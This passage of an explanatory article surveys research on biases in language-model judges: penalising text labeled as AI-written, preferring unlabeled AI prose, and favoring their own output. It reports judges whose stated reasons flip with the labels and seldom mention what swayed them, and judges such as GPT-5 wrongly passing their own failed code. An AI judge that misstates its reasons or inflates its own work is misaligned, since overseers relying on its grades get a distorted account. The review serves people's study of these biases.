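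| Models, neutral labels, temperature zero | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 |
| Models, "award-winning AI" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |
| 14 models judging texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

Swapping the labels multiplied the odds of choosing the AI text by 1.75 for people and 4.21 for models, so people chose the text labeled as human-written about 57% of the time and models about 67%.

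### How much larger is the models' bias?

The original labels named a celebrated author and a chatbot, so the bias may have reflected respect for Queneau as well as a preference for human writing. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI". The bias with plain labels was a third smaller, so Queneau's fame probably accounts for some of the 34.3 points, although Haverals and Martin describe the biases in both repeats as comparable to the original. People never saw the plain labels, and their bias might have shrunk with them too.

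The bias stayed nearly the same at temperature zero, a setting that removes randomness from the models' answers by making them always pick the most probable next word.

The models may also look more biased than people because they are more decisive. Counting the majority choice in each style gives a rough check. Under true labels, most people chose the AI text in 12 of the 30 styles, and people split evenly in two others. Under swapped labels, most people chose it in 23. If each even split counts as half a style, that is a bias of 33 points. A judge that had learned people's preferences perfectly and always gave the majority verdict would look about as biased as these models did. But pooling the models' verdicts in the same way raises their bias too, to 57 points (from 6 styles to 23). Decisiveness probably explains some of the gap between people and models, but not all of it.

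The human baseline also varies a lot between studies. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, ran the same three conditions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 16,200 judgments in total. Workers compared human texts with texts by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks:

| Task | No label | True labels | Swapped labels | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing encyclopedia introductions | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 |
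| Summarizing news | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 |
| Arguing for a position | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 |

As before, the percentages are the share of choices that went to the AI text. These people were as biased as the models in Haverals and Martin's main experiment. Zhu and colleagues didn't test models as judges, so we don't know whether models would have been even more biased on these texts. The difference between the two human samples could come from the tasks, the labels or the workers. A worker who wants to finish quickly can use the label as a shortcut, and even Haverals and Martin's participants decided faster with labels (about 90 seconds per pair) than without them (116 seconds).

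*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) finds that, at least for creative writing, human raters' bias against text labeled as AI-written persisted despite several interventions designed to reduce it. But disclosure doesn't always lower ratings. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), telling readers who wrote a research abstract increased their trust, even when a model had written all of it. The readers who weren't told had to guess the author, so suspicion may have lowered their ratings.

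### Praise and blame for the same words

The models in Haverals and Martin's study also explained their choices, and these explanations often reversed when the labels changed. One of Queneau's versions is a science fiction story full of invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". Claude Sonnet 4 described this vocabulary as evidence of real imagination when the label named Queneau as the author, but as a distraction from the story when the label credited the text to AI.

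Swapping the labels had one of its largest effects on the Cockney versions. Wright's translation spells out the accent, while GPT-4's version mostly uses slang. Models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials with true labels and in 35 of 39 with swapped labels.

The lipogram is the clearest case because anyone can check it. Wright's version never uses the letter "e", while GPT-4's uses it nine times. Models still chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 trials when it had the human label, compared with 11 of 38 when it had the AI label. GPT-4o Mini's stated reason for the choice was that the text never used "e". People chose GPT-4's version less often when it had the human label, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31 under the AI label. Haverals and Martin suggest that people applied the rule regardless of the label, but with so few participants per style, the difference could be due to chance.

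The researchers measured how common such reversals are in their second study, in which 14 models judged Queneau's texts against texts by all 14. In 5,846 cases, a model had explained its verdict on the same two texts under both sets of labels, and the verdict changed in 32.5% of them. Combined with the bias of 25.8 points, this implies that the verdict moved toward the human label in about 29% of cases and away from it in about 3%.

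Three other models then coded which criteria each explanation used. When both explanations made the same kind of argument, it switched sides in 31% of cases for vocabulary and spelling, 30% for formal rules and only 9% for clarity. Some qualities of a text thus seem harder to reinterpret than others.

We can learn little from these reversals about how the label affects the verdict. The prompt told the models to name their choice on the first line and explain it afterward, so an explanation had to support whatever the model had already chosen. At least one argument switched sides in 96% of the cases where the verdict changed, but in only 1% of the others. Reading a judge's reasons therefore won't reveal the bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) similarly found that judges seldom mentioned the authorship labels that had swayed them. Neither result has a human baseline, because Haverals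 and Martin asked people only for a choice.

### Labels on news, arguments and research papers

Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, found that people and models penalized disclosed AI use by about the same amount. They had 1,970 people, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B rate one news article, with or without a line saying that its author had used AI tools. The line lowered the models' ratings by 0.11 and 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and people's by less than 0.15. The models also had preferences that people lacked. Without the line, GPT-4o-mini rated the article higher when its author appeared to be Black, and Qwen did so when the author appeared to be a woman. The comparison rests on a single article, though, and *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that a label's effect on a judge's scores could be much larger for a particular document than on average.

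Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found the opposite of what Haverals and Martin did. They had 505 people and three models rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalization. Each person saw the same label on every comment. People's average ratings of the fallacious comments, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Label | Rating |
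|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| No label | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |

People rated badly argued comments higher when the label said a person wrote them, while labels saying AI wrote them made almost no difference compared with no label. Their ratings of sound comments hardly varied. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no significant difference between any two labels, so on this task the bias appeared only in people.

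Newer models can still have the bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the 13 models in Haverals and Martin's study, all of which were more biased than people. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" changed how often Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first text by 6 points for ordinary responses and 22 points for stories. For GPT-4o, the changes were 4 and 16 points. The task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model, perhaps because a judge can look for a fallacy but may have little besides the label to help it choose between two competent stories.

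It may also matter whether a model rates texts singly or compares them. Nahar and colleagues' models rated comments one at a time, so a human label never appeared next to an AI one. In Datta and Baitalik's test, expressions of doubt did not affect GPT-4o-mini's grades for single answers, but when it compared two correct answers, it nearly always chose the confident one. Authorship labels could likewise have more effect when a model compares two texts.

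Some of the latest models still give lower ratings when a label says that AI did most of the work. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and changed only the section on AI use. Five chat models and Jev, a typed decision model, then rated them from 0 to 10. Statements that the authors had used AI for polishing, coding or research advice made no significant difference. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision lowered the ratings from Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The largest drop among the chat models was 0.48 points.

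All six gave lower ratings when a statement said AI had done everything. Most of the drops were around half a point or less. Jev's was about 2.5 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's was 4.12 points when it gave only a rating and 0.51 when it wrote a review first. The statement that AI had done everything was the only one about AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content, which could account for some of the drop.

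Some doubt about a paper with no responsible author seems reasonable, but Leysen and colleagues argue that it should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data more closely. They say these reviewers lowered the rating without checking any of them. They didn't test human reviewers, but the pattern resembles a finding they cite from *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), where human readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing.

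### Did the models learn this from people?

Haverals and Martin think that models absorbed a human prejudice against machine creativity, and they suggest two ways this could have happened. The word "AI" may often appear near criticism in the pretraining text. Preference training may then teach models to treat human judgment as the standard, and so to defer to any text labeled as human-written.

Their experiment can't test either route, because it varied the labels but not the training. All the judges had been tuned to follow instructions. Comparing them with the pretrained versions of the same models, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy, would show whether the bias was there before tuning.

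A further difficulty with the preference-training route is that raters usually compare two answers that both come from models, with no author named, so a model can't learn from these pairs to favor text labeled as human. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the human bias could enter RLHF through raters who reward text that seems human, but this would teach a chatbot to sound human, not to trust a label. In any case, their workers couldn't reliably tell which texts were human, and slightly preferred the AI texts when there were no labels. Preference training could still contribute indirectly, for example by rewarding chatbots for being modest about what AI can do, but nobody has shown that it does.

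Pretraining is a more plausible source. People have often written that machine writing is flat and formulaic, and for most of the technology's history they were right. A model could have learned that an AI label predicts worse text, just as it could have learned that "I'm not sure" predicts a wrong answer. In these experiments the label doesn't predict worse text, because the researchers chose texts of similar appeal and assigned the labels themselves.

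If the models learned this bias from similar text, we would expect them to share it, and all 13 did lean toward the human label. But the size of the bias ranged from the equivalent of about 20 points for Llama 4 Maverick to about 68 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so something besides a shared culture must affect its strength, possibly tuning, general ability or decisiveness. Haverals and Martin also suggest that the bias may be intrinsic to this type of model, but 13 chat models leaning the same way is weak evidence for that.

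The models may instead have treated the label as a hint about the expected answer. The prompt introduced the base story as Queneau's and asked which version "more authentically" captured the style, so a model told that one version was by Queneau could reasonably take it as the reference answer. The plain labels removed his name from the two versions and reduced the bias, but a judge might still treat any mention of authorship as relevant to the answer.

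Other labels also sway judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, models preferred texts labeled as recent to texts labeled as old. They also ranked expert authors highest, followed by humans, language models and unknown authors. A simple dislike of AI writing wouldn't explain why they preferred it to writing by an unknown author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score. These results suggest that models use labels as general evidence of quality or of what the user wants, and that the preference for human authors is one case of this.

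A simple test would be to tell the judge that a coin flip decided which text got which label. A judge that uses labels as evidence or as hints should then ignore them, whereas an automatic association between "AI" and bad writing could persist despite the warning. Giving people the same warning would show whether their bias works the same way.

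## Model-written text without a label

Models tend to mark a text down when it is labeled as AI-written, but without a label they often prefer AI text to human text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, measured this preference in models and in people who read the same texts. On product descriptions, the models leaned toward the AI text and the people toward the human text.

### Two descriptions of the same thing

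The human texts were 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce website, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote their own versions. The same models then saw a human version and an AI version, in both orders, and had to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy.

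The model's source material differed by type of text. For products, GPT-4 turned the human description into a list of facts, and the model wrote from that list. For papers, the model was given everything except the abstract, along with a word limit, because without one its abstracts were two to three times as long as the originals. For films, it was given only the title and year and had to recall the plot, so its summary could differ from the human one in content as well as style.

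Thirteen research assistants, recruited through an online job board, supplied the human baseline. Six of them judged each kind of text, comparing the human versions with those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing which was which. This is how often people and models chose the AI version:

| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
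| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Decisiveness can't explain this gap, because a judge that learned people's preferences and always gave the more likely verdict would normally choose GPT-4's descriptions even less often than people did.

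The evidence of bias is weaker for abstracts, because people also leaned towards GPT-4's versions. These may be better abstracts, and a judge that had the same 61% preference in every pair, and always picked the version it preferred, would choose them every time. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, called the result for papers inconclusive for this reason. It also noted that an abstract's style is a sample of the paper's style, so it is somewhat reasonable to judge the paper by it. The style of an advertisement reveals much less about the product.

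The way the researchers counted people's "no preference" answers may exaggerate the gap. In the preprint's data, people chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times, chose the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The preprint gives the rate at which people chose GPT-4's abstract as 60%, which is 167 out of all 279 answers. Leaving out the "no preference" answers, as the researchers did with models' invalid ones, raises this to 65%. If the published figures follow the same method, the true gap for abstracts is about 12 points instead of 17.

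With only six judges per kind of text, one person with unusual tastes can move the average by several points. That hardly matters for the 53-point gap on products, but it could explain much of the 12-point gap on films.

### Style, polish and efficiency

In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the models were discriminating against human authors. The models might prefer certain features of style, whoever the author is. The human texts might also be less polished, especially if amateurs wrote them. And if developers train models to communicate effectively, a preference for effective prose may be efficient rather than prejudiced.

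Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al.*, answered that most of the human texts were expert work, because sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. The team included human judges to test whether the AI texts were more effective, and counts as bias only the amount by which models' preference for AI text exceeds people's.

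This is a good answer for products. People should have noticed if the human descriptions were clumsy, but they usually preferred them. The AI descriptions were based on the same facts as the human ones, so they contained little about the product that a model could detect and people could miss.

Kulveit and colleagues largely accept Yu's point about style. They say the models could be responding to features typical of AI prose without identifying the author, but that treating those features as evidence of a better product would still be a mistake. Both sides want larger and more varied groups of human judges.

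### Do models prefer their own text?

Laurito and colleagues wrote in the subtitle of their preprint that models favor "their own generated content", but the published subtitle refers to text generated by language models in general. The difference matters because each model might prefer only its own prose, or all models might prefer the same prose.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two possibilities using 21,828 valid choices from the study's public records. With five writers and five choosers, each kind of text gives 25 combinations. Żatuchin split the rate at which the chooser picked the AI text in each combination into parts:

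rate = overall average + appeal of the writer + leaning of the chooser + γ (only if writer and chooser are the same model) + error

If GPT-4 writes attractive text, its appeal raises the rate for every chooser. If Mixtral likes AI text in general, its leaning raises its rate for every writer. Only γ measures whether a model likes its own text more than these two effects predict. Because every model appears once as writer and once as chooser with itself, γ is just the average of the five own-text rates minus the average of the other 20:

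| | Own text | Other models' text | γ (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | | | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

To test whether +1.9 could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "own" model. Of the 120 possible assignments, 17, including the true one, gave a value at least as large. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 3.4 points, so it could easily have missed a preference of one or two points. Even a preference of that size would be far smaller than the gap of 41 to 59 points between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions.

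The choice rates varied about four times as much between combinations as random sampling would produce. For example, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54% of the time in one run and 70% in another, with the same prompts. A regression that treats every choice as independent ignores this extra variation, so a few erratic combinations can create a false result. Such a regression finds a highly significant preference for a model's own text, contrary to the more careful analysis.

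Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest, since a text tuned for one model will work for all models only if their preferences are similar. The analysis covers five older models choosing between short descriptions, and other tasks may give different results. For example, the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) describes research showing that models used in hiring may prefer résumés that the same model wrote.

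### How answer order hides part of the preference

Showing each pair in both orders doesn't remove position bias from these rates. A model that always picks the first text will choose the AI version exactly half the time, whatever it thinks of the prose. If order decides some of the pairs, the observed rate is:

observed rate = 0.5 × share decided by order + rate in the other pairs × (1 − share decided by order)

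Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks whichever text comes first in 80% of cases and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest. If the AI text comes first half the time, the model picks it in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 58% of all cases, which makes its strong preference for AI text look weak.

Żatuchin could check this in 27 of the 75 combinations. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the pairs, with a median of 40%. In one case, position bias made Llama 3.1 70B appear biased against its own product descriptions. Llama chose them 63% of the time, while the other models chose them about 83% of the time. Order decided 72% of Llama's pairs but only 26% of the others'. Solving the formula for the remaining pairs gives about 96% for Llama and 94% for the others.

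The observed rates therefore understate the models' preference for AI text, but the rates in the remaining pairs may overstate it because they exclude most of the close pairs.

### Newer models and more human judges

Model judges still prefer AI text with newer models, but people share this preference more than they did for product descriptions. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 441 ratings from 115 people, who scored stories from 1 to 5 on 11 scales, such as originality and fluency. Reddit users wrote 100 of the stories, and five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote another 100. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote none of the stories.

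The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on every scale. People scored them significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration, but their averages favored the AI stories on every scale except surprise. Averaged over the 11 scales, the AI stories led by 0.40 points with the judge and 0.14 with people. The scales' upper limit may have reduced the judge's lead, since it gave every AI story the maximum score on six of them. The judge's preference looks more like a stronger version of a weak human preference than one found only in models.

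The human baseline is flawed because Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, and about 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers. The stories were also available in English, but anyone who read them in Italian was comparing AI prose with AI prose. This could have hidden a human preference in either direction. The human and AI stories also responded to different prompts.

Human preferences also depend on the reader's expertise. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from creative writing programs compete with three models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. In blind comparisons, 28 expert judges chose the human text 82.7% of the time when the models worked only from a prompt. After the researchers trained the models on an author's complete works, the experts chose the AI text 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges consistently preferred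 the AI text. A model judge that favors AI fiction may therefore be close to lay readers' taste but far from experts' taste.

Results for research papers are mixed. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human-written papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A DeepSeek reviewer scored the AI paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper higher in 26%, even though the AI papers reported predicted results instead of results from real experiments. GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 reviewers also scored the AI paper higher more often than the human one.

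People who compared 15 of the pairs chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. This is weak evidence of a difference in taste. If two people judged each pair, the split was 17 choices to 10, which could be chance. The researchers also picked the pairs with the largest score gaps, where the reviewer was most likely to have overrated the AI paper.

These papers differed in substance as well as style, but Li and colleagues also tested style separately. They had a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters also tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement. They were more divided about which version seemed trustworthy or authentic.

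The preference persists among the models of 2026. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that standard judges preferred paper sections by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 to the original authors' sections 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. The paper treats these verdicts as errors because it assumes that expert human writing is better. That assumption needs checking with readers, because a recent model may well write a clearer section than many researchers.

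Other evidence also supports a shared taste. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that judges preferred AI summaries to human ones, even those written by smaller models. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording, which is consistent with judges responding to style.

### Why a label can have the opposite effect

Without labels, the models in Haverals and Martin's study chose the AI versions of Queneau's story only about half the time, so the preference for AI prose doesn't appear in every task. Their task was to pick the text that matched an unusual style, and typical AI polish may not help with a haiku or an imitation of Cockney.

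A model can prefer AI-written text and still penalize the AI label, because the text and the label are separate cues. Suppose a model chooses an unlabeled AI product description 89% of the time, which is odds of about 8 to 1. Swapping the labels in Haverals and Martin's study multiplied the odds of choosing the AI text by 4.21. If half of that effect (on a logarithmic scale) comes from labeling the AI text truthfully, the label divides the odds by about 2.05. The model would then still choose the AI description about 80% of the time. This is only an illustration, since the label's effect on product descriptions may be different.

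The combination also suggests that models don't apply their bias against AI authorship to unlabeled text. If they detected AI prose and treated it like text labeled as AI-written, they should choose it less often. Either they don't detect it, or detecting it doesn't affect their verdict the way a label does.

For people, the two cues may be harder to separate. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators distinguished AI text from human text with 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets. They did not always prefer the human text, particularly when they couldn't clearly tell the two apart. Laurito and colleagues' research assistants saw no labels, but they may have guessed which product descriptions came from AI and marked them down for that. Their 36% would then partly reflect prejudice against AI authors as well as dislike of the prose. Asking them to guess the author after each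 choice would have helped show how much.

### Where the taste could come from

Raters' labels probably did not directly teach models to choose AI text over human text, because most preference pairs contain two AI answers. But raters could have shaped the style that models now favor, both as writers and as judges. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes post-training data as selected for the polished, structured responses that raters prefer, and argues that training on this data makes models' writing less like ordinary human text.

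The result could be a style that people no longer like. Suppose raters usually choose the more polished of two answers, and a reward model learns that more polish is always better. Training will then make chatbots polish their prose until readers find it overdone, and a judge with the same preference won't mark it down. Product descriptions may be an example. In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues noted that descriptions tended to sound overstated when the prompt asked the model to attract buyers. But leaving out that request made little difference to most models' preference for GPT-4's descriptions, so sales talk can't fully explain that preference.

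On this account, the preference would be partly inherited from raters even though the research assistants didn't share it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's results with lay judges make this more plausible, since many people who label preference data are not expert writers either. But nobody has traced the preference from raters' labels to these models' choices.

Training on AI text can also create a preference for it without any human judgment. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) shows this in retrieval models, which search a collection for passages relevant to a question. The retrieval model Contriever strongly favored human text after training on human passages, but favored AI text after training on AI versions of the same collection. Only the training data differed, so it must have caused the change. The chat models used as judges have also learned from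 many AI-written examples, although their task is grading prose rather than retrieving it.

Some of the preference may arise earlier. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both pretrained models and models with further training overrated their own answers compared with a reference judgment. AI text may be more predictable to a model, and therefore more familiar. If so, models with similar pretraining would find much of the same text familiar, and could prefer it without learning to do so from raters or AI-written examples.

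The preference for model-written text also seems to require a somewhat capable judge. In the preprint, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 chose GPT-4's product descriptions 53% of the time, while the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions chose them 84% and 83% of the time. Position bias may have hidden some of the smallest model's preference.

Later training can change the preference. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) found that general model judges did especially badly when comparing human and AI writing, while reward models trained specifically to assess writing quality did best. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, adjusting the grading instructions to favor human-written examples was enough to make the judge prefer human sections in new papers. These corrections don't show where the preference came from. Researchers could investigate that by testing one model after each stage of training,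 as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy. Laurito and colleagues' product pairs would suit this test well because people and models clearly disagree about them.

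## A judge's preference for its own output

On some tasks, judges seem to rate their own output above equally good output from others, a tendency known as *self-preference*. But when models chose between product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries, they showed little sign of favoring their own text over other models' text.

A judge can't copy self-preference directly from raters' labels, because raters don't normally judge their own writing.

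The labels could still contribute indirectly. If they teach a model both to write polished answers and to reward polish, then when judging, it will score its own answers highly. Those high scores are a bias only if the judge rewards polish more than people do.

### Do people favor their own work?

A bias that is missing from the training data may still exist in people. Psychologists have found that people overvalue things they made themselves, a bias known as the IKEA effect. The usual explanations involve the effort people put in and the sense of competence they gain. Neither applies easily to a model judge, which has no memory of writing the answer and usually isn't told who wrote it.

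People also come to like things just because they have encountered them before, as the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1968. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) compare this effect to judges' preference for predictable text. That preference is a closer match to self-preference, since a model's own phrasing is usually the most predictable to it. But raters' labels would be a poor way for a model to learn self-preference, because they could teach it to like what is familiar to raters rather than what is familiar to the model.

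None of the experiments below had people write answers and then grade them blind among other people's answers, so they provide no human baseline for self-preference. Human judgments do provide an independent measure of how good a model's answers are.

### Using human scores to isolate the bias

A judge that gives its own answers the highest scores may simply have written the best answers. To separate the two possibilities, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers, one from each of nine models to each of 596 prompts. Three trained annotators rated every answer on six qualities, such as completeness and correctness, and the same nine models then rated the answers too. A regression compared the two sets of scores:

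judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (only if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (only if another model in its family did)

Here a covers the judge's general leniency and the quality being rated, and β measures how closely the judge follows the human score. Self-preference is γ, the extra credit the judge gives its own answers when the human score is the same. The last term, λ, is the corresponding credit for a related model's answers, as when one version of Claude judges another.

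Suppose a = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, with scores from 0 to 1. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge will give the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. If people instead give the judge's answer 0.3 and the other answer 0.6, the judge will give them 0.49 and 0.48. Judging by those scores alone, anyone would think the judge was impartial, even though people rated the other answer twice as high.

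The results differed by model:

| Judge | Own answers | Answers from related models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Overrated | Overrated |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Overrated | Overrated |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 2 | Almost no bias | Overrated |
| Llama 3 8B | Underrated | No clear bias |
| Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Large | Little or no bias | No clear bias |

The self-preference was only about 0.02 points, but most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so even a bias that small could decide which of two good models ranks higher. Llama 3 8B's negative result came largely from faithfulness, where it marked its own answers down for adding unrelated information, although people saw little difference between models.

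Judges also gave longer answers higher scores, but this association nearly disappeared once the regression included the human scores. Judges in this dataset therefore seem to have favored length about as much as people did.

The estimates of γ depend on how well the human scores capture quality. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If GPT-4o's answers are better than average and the human scores reflect only part of the difference, the regression will attribute the rest to bias when GPT-4o scores its own answers higher, even if those scores are accurate. For the same reason, a weak model would appear to underrate its own answers. The results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit this pattern, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's don't. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report similar results when they used scores from other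 models instead of the human ones.

### When a perfect judge looks biased

Noise in the human judgments can distort the results more when a study uses votes. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight judges with voters on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest of any judge, and three of the others slightly underrated their own answers.

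An unbiased judge could get a result like GPT-4's. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 pairs, or 88%. Suppose GPT-4's answer was actually better in 95 of every 100 pairs, and voters picked the worse answer by mistake 10% of the time. About 14 of the 100 votes would go against GPT-4, but its answer would be worse in only four or five of those 14 pairs. A judge that always identified the better answer would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, a difference of 67 points.

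A safer way to test for self-preference is to keep the answer the same and change the judge. If a judge ranks its own answer higher than other judges do, the answer's quality can't easily explain the difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used this method on medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges did. The effect remained after adjusting for answer order and for how generous each judge was.

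### How much of it is guessing?

Some studies measure self-preference by counting how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is the worse of the two. But a judge that guessed would do this half the time, and a judge is most likely to guess on these questions because it couldn't answer them well itself.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control. They replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the alternative, and measured how often the judge picked the substitute:

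self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

On a set of math problems, for example, Qwen2.5 72B picked its own wrong answer 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, so its self-preference was 20 points instead of 54. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Judge | Math | Multiple choice | Code |
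|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | +20.0 | +19.3 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | +23.3 | +9.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +1.4 | +0.9 | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |

The figures for the large models are rough because they made few mistakes. Qwen2.5 72B had only 20 wrong answers in math.

Roytburg and colleagues report that judges' uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The abstract words this figure differently, but the detailed results fit this reading, since 89.6% is the simple average of the reductions across 50 combinations of judge and dataset. In some combinations the reduction exceeded 100% because the judge picked the substitute more often than its own answer. Counting those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

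The large reduction is unsurprising, because the original measure counted every wrong choice as self-preference. The average also hides differences between models. For Qwen2.5 72B, the control removed 60% to 69% of the measured self-preference, leaving about a third. Larger models generally had more left than smaller ones, which matters because developers tend to use large models as judges.

The control works only if the substitute is about as hard to reject as the judge's own answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar though less precise results.

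### Making the same mistake twice

A judge may also overlook its own errors because it misreads the question the same way each time. A model that misreads a programming problem when writing code may misread it again when checking that code.

This could explain some striking results in Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had 12 judges decide whether answers met particular criteria. For two of their benchmarks, a computer program could verify the criteria, for example by running a test on a piece of code. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed a failed criterion:

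ratio = error rate on the judge's own failures / average error rate on unrelated models' failures

GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 128 of the 337 tests it had failed, or 38%. For unrelated models' code, its error rate averaged 1.9%, so the ratio of the two rates was about 20. The ratio was 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and between 0.8 and 2.2 for the other ten judges.

Good programmers make subtler mistakes, so GPT-5's failures may be harder for any judge to detect. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was still between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 is the judge most likely to share the misunderstanding behind its own code.

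The other verifiable benchmark used simple instructions that are hard to misunderstand, such as writing without commas. On that benchmark, the ratio was clearly above 1 for only two of the 12 judges. GPT-5's result was uncertain because the model failed only 32 of the instructions.

A judge that repeats a mistake when grading its own work scores that work higher, though this isn't a preference in the ordinary sense. The effect doesn't have to come from human raters.

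### Familiar text

Some of what remains may come from a general preference for predictable text. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a given model:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

A token is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 4 means the model gave each token a probability of about one in four on average. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a judge that rewards low perplexity will tend to favor its own output even if it can't identify who wrote it.

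Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. Other systems had written the summaries, so this isn't a test of self-preference. An earlier OpenAI model supplied the perplexities. The table shows the average perplexity of summaries that received a low rating (2) or the top rating (5):

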